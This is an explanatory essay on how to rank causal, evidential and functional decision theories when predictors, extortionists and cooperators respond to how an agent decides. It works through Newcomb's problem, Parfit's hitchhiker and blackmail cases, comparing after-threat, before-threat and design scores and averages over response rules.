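# Ranking decision theories when other agents respond to the theory an agent uses

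## Why the problems an agent meets depend on how it decides

A decision theory is a general rule for how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose among options given what it believes and wants. Under most of the theories in dispute, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines expected utility as the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The dispute is over the probabilities, because "How likely is that outcome if I do this?" can be read in more than one way, and in some cases the readings lead to opposite choices.

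Philosophers have argued for half a century about which decision theory is rational. Someone who has to pick a theory, for their own use or for a machine they are building, may care more about which theory's followers end up better off. The obvious way to find out is to list the problems an agent is likely to meet, see how each theory's followers fare in each one, and take the average. This runs into trouble when other agents adjust their behaviour to how they expect someone to decide, because followers of different theories then face different problems.

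### Three theories and two boxes

The two older theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor is an agent that acts on a forecast of what another agent will or would do. Before the agent chose, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor's past forecasts were right 99% of the time.

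Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects it expects to be best. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. Let p be the probability that the box contains the million. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. A predictor can follow the same argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the CDT agent usually gets $1,000.

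Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Learning that it will take one box would make the agent 99% confident that the million is there, for an expected $990,000. Learning that it will take both would make it only 1% confident, for an expected $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third rule. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. A good predictor works from an accurate model of the agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to working calculators doing the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. It makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. So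 the FDT agent compares a world in which its procedure yields one-boxing with a world in which it yields two-boxing, and in each world the predictor has probably foreseen the choice. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises EDT as picking the action with the best news value, and FDT as picking how one would like every instance of one's decision function to behave. The two rules recommend different actions when an act is bad news about something that no forecast of the agent influenced.

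In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get rich and two-boxers mostly do not. David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, reports the resulting taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*: "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Causal decision theorists usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* has a sharper complaint, that comparing long-run riches is unfair when the people compared had different opportunities. Their opportunities do differ, since the one-boxer typically chooses in front of a full box and the two-boxer in front of an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor cares only about the act, not the reasoning behind it, so anyone can have the million by predictably taking one box.

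### Ranking by expected performance

To rank theories by expected performance, take each problem in turn, multiply the payoff that a theory's followers get in it by the probability of meeting it, and add up the results:

V(T) = P(1) × u(T, 1) + P(2) × u(T, 2) + …

Here u(T, 1) is what a follower of theory T gets in problem 1, and P(1) is the probability of meeting problem 1. P(1) does not depend on T, so every theory is compared on the same problems with the same probabilities. These problems and their probabilities form a fixed distribution.

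Two problems illustrate this. The first is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a possible 100 in the opaque box and 10 in the transparent one. The second is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Half of all people have the lesion, which always causes cancer, and nothing else does. Avoiding cancer is worth 100 and smoking is worth 10. CDT agents smoke, since smoking does no harm, and they average 60. EDT agents abstain, since smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, and they average 50. FDT agents smoke because whether they have the lesion, unlike the prediction in Newcomb's problem, does not depend on the output of their decision procedure.

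| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Average if each is equally likely | Average if Newcomb's problem comes up 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 10 | 60 | 35 | 57.5 |
| EDT | 100 | 50 | 75 | 52.5 |
| FDT | 100 | 60 | 80 | 62 |

The sum ranks the theories whatever the probabilities are. CDT and EDT change places when Newcomb's problem makes up exactly a tenth of the list, so ranking those two requires finding out how common such predictors are, which is an ordinary but hard empirical question. The EDT row is open to dispute, though. Under some versions of EDT, an agent smokes in the lesion case and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which would give those versions the same row as CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the lesion puzzle is confused, because if no EDT agent smokes, there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion among EDT agents.

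A ranking of this kind needs a list of problems, because no theory wins on every conceivable list. Yudkowsky and Soares grant this, since one can always invent a mind reader who gives a million to followers of EDT and nothing to anyone else. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How can we compare decision theories?*, concluded that one theory can be better than another only for some class of problems. The post supposed that the class we want is the problems we are likely to face in the real world, and asked whether anyone had a good formalism for that, which the formula above seems to provide.

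Newcomb's problem fits the formula even though it contains a predictor, because its description starts before the forecast. Followers of every theory meet the same predictor, who fills the box by the same rule. How the predictor treats them affects their payoffs (10 against 100) but not the probabilities. Most descriptions of decision problems start later, when the agent has to choose.

### The hitchhiker

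Derek Parfit (1984) imagined breaking down at midnight in a desert, with only one other driver nearby. He offers the driver a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But he is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, and "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he will not pay. The driver can see this in his face and refuses, so Parfit spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that he cannot solve the problem by deciding to keep the promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

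In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying, the lift costs $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in town, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT agent does not pay once it reaches town, because paying gains it nothing there. An EDT agent does not pay either. In Newcomb's problem its choice is evidence about a box it cannot see into, but here it already knows it is safe, so paying would be evidence only that it is poorer. Drivers therefore leave both agents in the desert. An FDT agent pays, because it considers what would follow if its decision procedure yielded "pay" in town, including that the driver would foresee this and stop. It behaves like an updateless agent, which follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations, even when, given those observations, carrying it out brings no further benefit.

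The fact that payers do better does not settle whether paying is rational. Parfit argued that someone who accepts a purely self-interested account of reasons can consistently hold that it is rational to become trustworthy but irrational to pay when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position on Newcomb's problem, that one should cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is a mistake. Ranking theories by performance does not resolve this disagreement, because it measures only how well their followers do.

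In this example, rescue is worth 100, the fare costs 10, being left behind is worth 0, and the driver's forecast is perfect.

| | Agents who would pay | Agents who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in town, after rescue | 90 | 100 |
| Payoff if left in the desert | 0 | 0 |
| Share who reach town | all | none |
| What they get on average | 90 | 0 |

Suppose an evaluator treats "in town, owing a fare" and "left in the desert" as two problems with a fixed distribution over them, where w is the probability of being in town. Payers then score 90w and non-payers 100w, so non-payers score higher for every w above zero and tie at w = 0, although payers actually receive 90 and non-payers nothing. Better data would not help, because an evaluator who interviewed payers would find that they were always in town, set w at 1, and conclude that refusing to pay is worth 100, which no non-payer has ever received.

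The payoffs in the table are correct, but payers and non-payers should not be given the same chance of reaching town. The two groups meet different problems because others respond to how they expect each group to act. A theory's induced distribution consists of the problems its followers meet after others have responded to them, along with the probability of each problem. In the formula, P(1) becomes P(1 | T), the probability that someone who follows T meets problem 1.

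Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches the same distinction from statistics. Sjölander complains that writers on the subject declare one theory better than another without defining good performance, and defines it as the average utility a population would get if a policy-maker could make everyone in it follow the theory. CDT is then guaranteed to do at least as well as EDT if the agents' beliefs are correct where their theory relies on them, and if the theory affects their utility only through the acts it leads to. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because a theory can also affect utility through the forecast.

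The ranking of CDT and EDT in this problem depends on how much the predictor's forecasts change with the theory people follow. Let Δ be the rise in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander shows that, if EDT agents one-box, CDT beats EDT only when Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is one in a thousand. A predictor who goes by age, sex and schooling alone would make the same forecasts under either theory, so Δ would be zero and CDT would win. A predictor who picks up even faint traces of how people reason favours EDT.

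### Predictors, extortionists and cooperators

The same trouble can arise without a deadly desert or a near-perfect lie detector. A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* tells a parable about paper, stone and scissors. A player sends a scientist to observe the opponent, who plays paper 35% of the time, stone 32% and scissors 33%. Scissors is the best reply to that record, so the player chooses it every time. This works at first, but then the opponent catches on and starts playing stone, and the player's results become dreadful. The scientist's figures were accurate when he collected them, but they stopped being accurate because the player acted on them.

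Agents who respond in this way have various motives. Newcomb's predictor has no significant motive and just forecasts choices and fills boxes. An extortionist threatens harm to get paid, and so has reason to prefer victims who will pay. A cooperator, such as the driver, helps people who can be expected to give something back. Extortionists and cooperators will often be predictors too, because they gain nothing by threatening someone who won't pay or helping someone who won't give anything back.

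*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the agent's way of deciding only has to be an input to the other agents' decisions, so they don't need to think as it does. Game theorists routinely study opponents who model each other. Forecasts of people are usually rough. MacDermott and colleagues expect the stronger cases to be more common among AI systems, whose code or model weights other agents can copy or inspect.

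In the extortion case, suppose a victim who pays the ransom loses 10, a victim of a carried-out threat loses 50, and an agent whom nobody threatens gets 0. The worked examples use these figures, along with 100 for rescue and 10 for the fare, and assume perfect prediction unless stated otherwise. Being known to pay brings the driver, for a net gain of 90, but it may also bring the extortionist, for a loss of 10.

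One could try to keep the fixed distribution by starting the hitchhiker problem earlier, in the desert, before the driver decides. Everyone then faces the same problem, and the formula correctly gives 90 to those who pay and 0 to the rest. But this works only if the evaluator already knows how the driver responds and has some reason to think that nobody responded to the traveller even earlier. Giving each theory its own induced distribution avoids choosing a starting point, but Gallow's two-boxer would object that the people compared had different opportunities. Can one fixed distribution still rank decision theories when other agents respond to how the theories' followers decide, and if not, what can replace it?

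## Settling what is compared and what is held fixed

An evaluator who wants one fixed distribution has to specify when two agents face the same problem. In the extortion case, the ranking depends on this choice, because payers end up either 40 ahead of refusers or 10 behind them depending on where the evaluator starts counting.

### Three ways to score one blackmail case

FDT does worst on an after-threat score, which counts only agents who have already received a threat. Among these agents, payers lose 10 and refusers lose 50. CDT and EDT agents pay, because paying has better effects and is also better news, while FDT agents refuse.

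Suppose instead that the evaluator starts counting before the extortionist has chosen a target. The extortionist predicts perfectly and threatens only agents who would pay, so payers still lose 10 but refusers lose nothing. On this before-threat score, FDT does best. The evaluator is now scoring a policy, meaning what an agent would do in every situation it might face, including those that never arise. A refuser is never threatened because it would have refused.

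An engineer who builds agents may also be free to choose the agents' goals. Suppose a CDT agent dislikes submitting to threats, so that if it pays, it loses d on top of the ransom. It then loses 10 + d by paying and 50 by refusing. If d is greater than 40, it refuses, and the extortionist foresees this and makes no threat. On the design score, this CDT agent ties with the FDT agent at zero.

| | CDT agent, ordinary goals | FDT agent, ordinary goals | CDT agent that minds submitting by more than 40 |
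|---|---|---|---|
| After-threat score | −10 | −50 | left out |
| Before-threat score | −10 | 0 | left out |
| Design score | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The dispute is over which row tells us how good a decision theory is.

### Comparing choices in the same situation

Philosophers defended something like the after-threat score decades before FDT. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave CDT one of its first full statements in 1978, argued that riches are poor evidence of rationality. Gallow retells their argument as a game with two transparent boxes. Fred finds a million dollars in one box and takes only that, leaving the $1,000 he can see in the other, while Erica finds the first box empty. Fred ends up richer, but Erica, who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, agrees that he made a mistake. She says that his riches don't count against her because he had different evidence,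 so they were making different choices. In her view, two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

Two-boxers make a similar excuse in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis protested that nobody had given them "any choice about whether to have a million", since the box was already empty when they chose. He still called the dispute a standoff. He had looked for an argument, on grounds that one-boxers would accept, that a predictor can always make irrational people rich, but the obvious one failed. In that argument, a predictor announces a million for whichever choice EDT condemns. Once the agent believes this, making that choice would be excellent news, so EDT recommends the same choice it is supposed to condemn, which is a contradiction. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could reward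 irrationality, unless the agent doesn't expect the reward.

Gallow's two-boxer, Chloe, suggests a way to equalise opportunities. To judge whether followers of B chose well, score the alternative A in the run of situations that followers of B expect to meet:

R(A | B) = P(state 1 | B) × u(A, state 1) + P(state 2 | B) × u(A, state 2) + …

With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 in their own long run and two-boxers average $101,000 in theirs. But one-boxing in the two-boxers' long run would average only $100,000, which is $1,000 less than two-boxing. Applied to extortion with a perfect predictor, the formula gives these results:

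| | In the situations payers meet | In the situations refusers meet |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if threatened | −10 | 0 |
| Refuse if threatened | −50 | 0 |

Within a column, paying is never worse than refusing. But all payers are in the top left cell and get −10, while all refusers are in the bottom right and get 0, so no agent is in the other two cells.

Chloe has to revise her proposal because of another game. A predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose, and it is right 80% of the time. A player who keeps choosing the same door averages $20 and would have averaged $80 from the other. This is true for both doors, so either choice is wrong under her proposal.

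Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) applies a same-situation standard to blackmail. In his example, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane. He answers the argument that people who refuse rarely receive threats by saying that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

A commenter objected that a perfect blackmailer never threatens anyone who would refuse, so Schwarz was scoring FDT agents in a situation they cannot be in. Schwarz replied that his blackmailer was extremely reliable but fallible. This answers the objection, but the ranking still depends on whether we score only the agents who are threatened or all agents. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in a hundred, that refuser loses 50, which is worse than the 10 a payer loses, but refusers as a group lose only 0.5 on average.

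In the same exchange, Schwarz proposed judging theories by how well they do in many different problems, "no matter how these problems came about". In effect, this fixes the distribution of problems and starts each one when the agent has to choose. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally beat selfish FDT agents on this test, and in cases like blackmail they do. But the same procedure ranked non-payers above payers in the hitchhiker case, even though drivers leave non-payers in the desert. Schwarz admits he cannot prove his test is the better one.

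The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, grants that if a reliable predictor blackmails only people who would hand over $100, it is better to be someone who wouldn't. But the blogger argues that a disposition can be beneficial without being rational, and that once the threat has arrived, the rational choice is to pay. In another example, everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only the people it expects to cut off one of their legs thirty years later. Waking up may well be worth losing a leg, but someone who has already been awake for thirty years gains nothing by cutting it off.

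An evaluator can accept this distinction and still use the before-threat score, which measures only how well people with a given policy do.

### Comparing policies

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should consider that if its action were different, it might have observed something different, such as no blackmail letter. On this view, an agent's policy affects which situation it reaches, so a score that starts after the threat leaves out the main benefit of refusing. They also point out that CDT and EDT agents would pay to bind themselves in advance to refuse. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had, which saves the cost of the binding.

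The Bomb case in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes this way of choosing look terrible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted Left, she would have kept that box empty. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

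FDT recommends Left. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for a principle that any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility.

Before the prediction, though, a policy of taking Left looks like a good choice. An agent that always takes Right always pays $100, while one that always takes Left pays nothing and burns to death only if the predictor errs. Left therefore has the smaller expected loss unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

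It's hard to have sensible intuitions about a predictor with no apparent motive. Suppose instead that a criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, he has wasted an attack and may face the police, so he predicts the company's answer and attacks only if he expects it to pay. He too errs once in a trillion trillion times. Always refusing looks like an ordinary business policy, under which the company almost always keeps both its data and its $100, and very rarely loses the data.

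People willingly take similar losses in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Someone who rejects a lopsided offer loses money, but proposers who expect such rejections offer more.

The ransomware story does not refute MacAskill. He could still say that the company should pay once the data are gone, if no future attacker will learn that it paid. He and the other critics are judging what an agent does after an attack has happened, while FDT's defenders are judging the whole policy, including the cases where no attack happens.

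In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski proposed that anyone stating such a problem should have in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it. He calls this the "construction" and proposed scoring agents on how they deal with it. In Bomb, the construction includes the prediction and its error rate. It should also include what the simulated agent sees, which another commenter noticed MacAskill leaves open. Without that detail, nobody can work out how an agent would fare if its choice depended on the note.

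MacAskill worried that scoring by earlier expectations would make agents ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus. Scoring by the earlier expectation seems to mean they should order avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what the agent finds out, and "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado" even by the earlier expectation. Judging the policy and judging the act lead to the same recommendation in ordinary cases like this one, but to different ones in cases like Bomb, where someone has already acted on a forecast of what the agent would do.

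### What an engineer would count

Schwarz accepts part of the case for scoring policies. He agrees that it makes sense to count the problems an agent attracts, at least if they result from its own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to get the most utility over its lifetime. Schwarz allows that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours, but he thinks the answer depends on the environment, the measure of success and what the agents care about.

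The environment can favour either FDT agents or CDT agents. Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT agents a choice between bad and worse options while giving CDT agents great ones. No sensible engineer would build an FDT agent for that world.

Schwarz gives a less blatant example in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. In Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if and only if she thinks the agent would two-box in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, but agents who would one-box in the original get $1,000, while those who would two-box get $1,001,000. If the forecasts in both games are perfect, one-boxers do better overall only when the original makes up at least slightly more than half of the games they play.

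Schwarz says that without more information about the world, we can't tell which disposition would do better. A commenter replied that people constantly use character to decide whom to trust, which is much like Newcomb's problem, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about human life, but it is an empirical claim about which predictors are common, so it fits Schwarz's point that the ranking depends on the environment.

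Schwarz replied to the commenter that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about money or years in prison, but that real people also have other goals, including integrity, a good reputation and punishing unfair offers. He had already used this idea in his critique of FDT, where he proposed an alternative to the FDT agent, a CDT agent so proud that it would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit.

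Changing an agent's goals also works in the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners get 1 year each if both keep silent and 5 years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish CDT agent confesses, because this shortens her sentence whatever the other does. If she minds the other's sentence as much as her own, she adds the two together. When the other keeps silent, the total is 2 years if she also keeps silent and 10 if she confesses. When the other confesses, the total is 10 years whatever she does. She therefore has no reason to confess. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. He accepts that it would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because he thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

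Engineers may find this good advice, but it makes the design score a poor ranking of decision theories, since the proud agent succeeds because of its goals. The evaluator must also decide whose utility to count. Suppose that d is 45 and the extortionist threatens the proud agent by mistake. Measured by its own utility, the agent does well to refuse, losing 50 instead of 55. An engineer who only wanted it to avoid losses sees it lose 50 when it could have lost 10. To compare agents with different goals, the evaluator has to use the same measure of utility for all of them.

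The measure is open to dispute even if the goals are fixed. MacAskill finds several meanings of "gets the most utility" in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including the total over a lifetime, the average if an agent faces the same dilemma repeatedly, and results in possible worlds other than the agent's own. Yudkowsky and Soares say anyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, and that if people there burned FDT agents at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He also thinks her best procedure would be a collection of rough heuristics, because no human brain could run CDT, EDT or FDT from moment to moment.

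MacAskill prefers to use CDT to assess acts and agents separately. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is a cooperator, for example because others can tell what sort of person one is. An evaluator can then report both the after-threat and the before-threat score without deciding which one measures rationality.

If the evaluation starts before the threat, we must also decide how far back to go. In Schwarz's case Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent. An evaluator who starts before the father's choice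 will credit the policy with the son's existence, but an engineer building the son will start later and count only the misery.

Evaluators can also go wrong by comparing the wrong groups. Bentham's Bulldog argues that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion case because they are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. Smokers are less healthy than abstainers in a population where the lesion decides who smokes. But if everyone followed EDT, just as many people would have the lesion, and everyone would give up smoking without becoming any healthier. With the earlier figures, they would average 50 instead of 60.

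### When two agents face the same problem

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) distinguishes three possible meanings of "the same problem". He begins with a game designed as a counterexample to any chosen decision theory, X. The player may take only one of two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The transparent box contains $1,000. The organiser works out what X recommends in this game, then leaves the opaque box empty if X permits taking it and puts $2,000 inside otherwise. The player knows all this.

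If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who does the opposite gets $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who does the opposite gets $1,000. If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, and a theory that always picks the transparent box does at least as well as X. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of one particular FDT agent, and they consider it unfair to that agent.

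Followers of X can't use Chloe's excuse, because every player finds the same boxes with the same contents. The organiser doesn't need to predict the player or know which theory the player follows. A defender of X could still say that its followers face a different problem from everyone else, and Skalse's distinctions show what that would mean.

Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same states and actions, the actions have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before deciding. They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

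In Skalse's game, a follower of X and a follower of a rival theory are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theories they follow, their situations differ epistemically. For the follower of X, taking the opaque box would be evidence that X permits taking it, and hence that the box is empty, while for the other follower it would be no evidence of what X permits. So the game is not a counterexample to X if "the same problem" requires epistemic equivalence.

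A serious drawback of that reply is that it also disqualifies many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent and an EDT agent who know their own theories can predict their own choices and infer what the opaque box contains. They have different beliefs, so by this standard they face different problems, and we can't use their winnings to compare their theories. Only agents who can't predict their own choices could still face the same problem.

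Skalse also considers saying that X is right to recommend the transparent box, even though the rival gets more, because X's followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. The before-threat score uses this reasoning, since it takes into account that a different recommendation would change what is in the box. But the rival doesn't seem to be making a mistake either, so the right choice would have to depend on which theory the player follows.

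The after-threat score assumes that the payer and the refuser are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. Both have read the same letter, have the same two options and would lose the same amount under each option. Their beliefs may still differ, because a refuser who knows it will refuse can infer that the extortionist made a mistake. An evaluator may reasonably ignore this difference because it doesn't change what either agent would lose by paying or refusing, but it means the situations are not epistemically equivalent in Skalse's strict sense.

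The before-threat score assumes physical equivalence between choices of policy. Every agent can adopt a policy of paying or refusing, and each policy leads to the same result whoever adopts it. Experiential equivalence also holds if the evaluator treats the agents as choosing policies before the extortionist acts, but it fails once payers have received letters and refusers have not. Epistemic equivalence may not hold even at the start, because agents who know their own policies will have different expectations about getting a letter.

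The design score also drops the requirement that the agents be physically equivalent, because the proud agent assigns a different utility to paying. The only things still held fixed across agents are the evaluator's standard and the extortionist's rule for choosing targets. An evaluator must specify that rule before calculating either a before-threat score or a design score.

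## Describing other agents by rules of response

A response rule describes how an agent acts, given what it knows of the agent it faces. The extortionist in the blackmail case applied one such rule, "threaten people who would give in", to every agent, although only some agents received threats. An evaluator can also use response rules to model drivers, predictors and everyone else who reacts to others. A driver's rule might be "stop for travellers who would pay". The evaluator can then fix the probability of meeting someone who follows each rule, instead of the probability of each problem. Followers of every theory then meet the same people, even if those people give them different problems.

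### Averaging over response rules

The value of a theory T becomes

V(T) = P(rule 1) × U(T, rule 1) + P(rule 2) × U(T, rule 2) + …

P(rule 1) is the probability of encountering someone who acts by rule 1, and it does not depend on T. U(T, rule 1) is what T's followers earn on average from their policy once that person has responded to it. A problem without predictors or extortionists, such as the smoking lesion, can also be described by a rule, under which the rest of the world does the same thing whoever it faces.

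The induced distribution follows from the same ingredients:

P(problem 1 | T) = P(rule 1) × P(problem 1 | rule 1, T's policy) + P(rule 2) × P(problem 1 | rule 2, T's policy) + …

Suppose one encounter in ten is with the driver from the hitchhiker case, and another one in ten is with a responsive threatener, an extortionist who threatens only people expected to pay. A share p of encounters is with someone who dislikes functional decision theory and fines people 100 for following it. Nothing important happens in the rest.

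As before, CDT agents get 0 from each driver and lose 10 to each extortionist, so their value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1. EDT agents behave the same way and also score −1. FDT agents get 90 from each driver and lose nothing to extortionists, but they lose 100 whenever they meet the person who fines them, which happens with probability p. Their value is 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 − 100p = 9 − 100p. FDT therefore scores higher than CDT and EDT when p is below 0.10 and lower when p is above 0.10.

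With p at 0.05, the two groups meet these situations:

| Situation | CDT agents | FDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the desert | 10% | never |
| In town, owing a fare | never | 10% |
| Facing a threat | 10% | never |
| Fined for following FDT | never | 5% |
| Nothing of importance | 80% | 85% |

Multiplying each share by its payoff and adding the results gives −1 for CDT and 4 for FDT, which matches the formula. The two columns have no important situation in common, so neither could serve as a fixed distribution for both theories.

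In effect, the formula starts every problem before the other agent responds, as the usual description of Newcomb's problem does. Using it requires knowing which rules people act by and how common each one is, which may be hard to find out. The formula also assumes that the mix of rules stays the same whichever theory people follow. That may be false if drivers and extortionists choose their rules with their targets in mind.

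*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar average for measuring learning programs. It scores a program by its weighted average reward over "extended environments", which can run a copy of the program and base rewards on what the program would do in situations it is not in. Simpler environments get more weight, with each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halving its weight. The weights therefore depend on the programming language used for the descriptions, and one of the paper's proofs relies on a language that gives almost all the weight to a single environment. Such weights may suit a general measure of ability, but someone ranking decision theories for use needs to know how often situations occur, such as meeting an extortionist, and the weights don't measure this.

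The same paper shows why U has to depend on the whole policy. Two programs may act alike in every situation that either will ever reach and still receive different rewards. In the paper's example, the environment gives a reward of 1 at the outset if the program would do *a* right after doing *b*, and 0 otherwise. Neither program ever does *b*, but only one would follow it with *a*. Similarly, someone who would refuse to pay an extortionist and someone who would pay may behave identically until an extortionist threatens only the second.

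### From a theory to a policy

To use the formula, an evaluator has to know what policy each theory produces, and that policy can depend on more than the theory. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) write response rules as "dependence functions", which take the probability that an agent would choose each act and return the probabilities of the other agents' acts. Once the agent's policy has fixed those probabilities, an ordinary chance process leads to an outcome. For example, if a predictor fills the opaque box with probability 75% for one-boxers and 25% for two-boxers, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $251,000.

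CDT agents normally two-box here. But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent cannot tell whether it is real or the simulation. If the predictor is perfect and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either, a CDT agent that cares about the real agent's winnings should take one box. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000, and if it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000, for an average gain of $499,500. Cooper and colleagues found that when the others' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, one can assign the agent beliefs about which one it is that make CDT permit the policy that looked best in advance. When that behaviour can jump suddenly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work.

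A theory can permit the best policy without requiring it, as the extortion case shows. Suppose that the extortionist simulates the target reading a threat, and sends a real threat only if the simulated target pays. A CDT agent that expects to pay will reason that there is both a simulated reader and a real one, and that it is equally likely to be either. Refusing saves 10 if it is the simulation and loses an extra 40 if it is real, so it pays. A CDT agent that expects to refuse will reason that real refusers never receive a threat, so it must be the simulation, and refusing will prevent a real threat. It therefore refuses. Both agents follow CDT and correctly predict their own choice, but the first loses 10 in each such encounter and the second loses nothing. The score of −1 for CDT above is based on the assumption that CDT agents are sure they are real.

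### Responses to the theory itself

The person who fines FDT agents is responding to the theory they follow, whatever they would do. A CDT agent who paid drivers and refused extortionists would have the same policy as an FDT agent but would pay no fine. A rule of response is label-based if it treats two agents with the same policy differently because they follow different theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside. One of their examples is "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It usually does badly, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards its followers and punishes everyone else. They therefore restrict their claim for FDT to "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. They say FDT appears to do better than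 CDT and EDT in all such problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses to a rival. They present this only as a promising start, because they have no satisfactory formal definition of fairness.

The restriction can exclude a great deal. An employer who hires only people known to return lost wallets is responding to behaviour outside the dilemma at hand, the job interview, so the interview is unfair by the wording in the FDT paper. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017) gives a broader definition of fairness, under which payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. The interview is fair by that definition, and so is Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon pays people for being two-boxers in a different game. An evaluator who wants to count the benefits of a good reputation needs the broader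 definition.

Both definitions have trouble with Yudkowsky and Soares's game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of one particular FDT agent. They call that agent Fiona and their CDT agent Carl. If there are two buttons and the copy presses the red one, everyone who presses red loses, whatever theory they follow. The punishment depends only on the act, so the game seems fair by either definition. But Fiona always loses, because whichever button she settles on, her copy settles on it too, while Carl may win. (If she and the copy could each flip a private coin, she would lose only half the time.)

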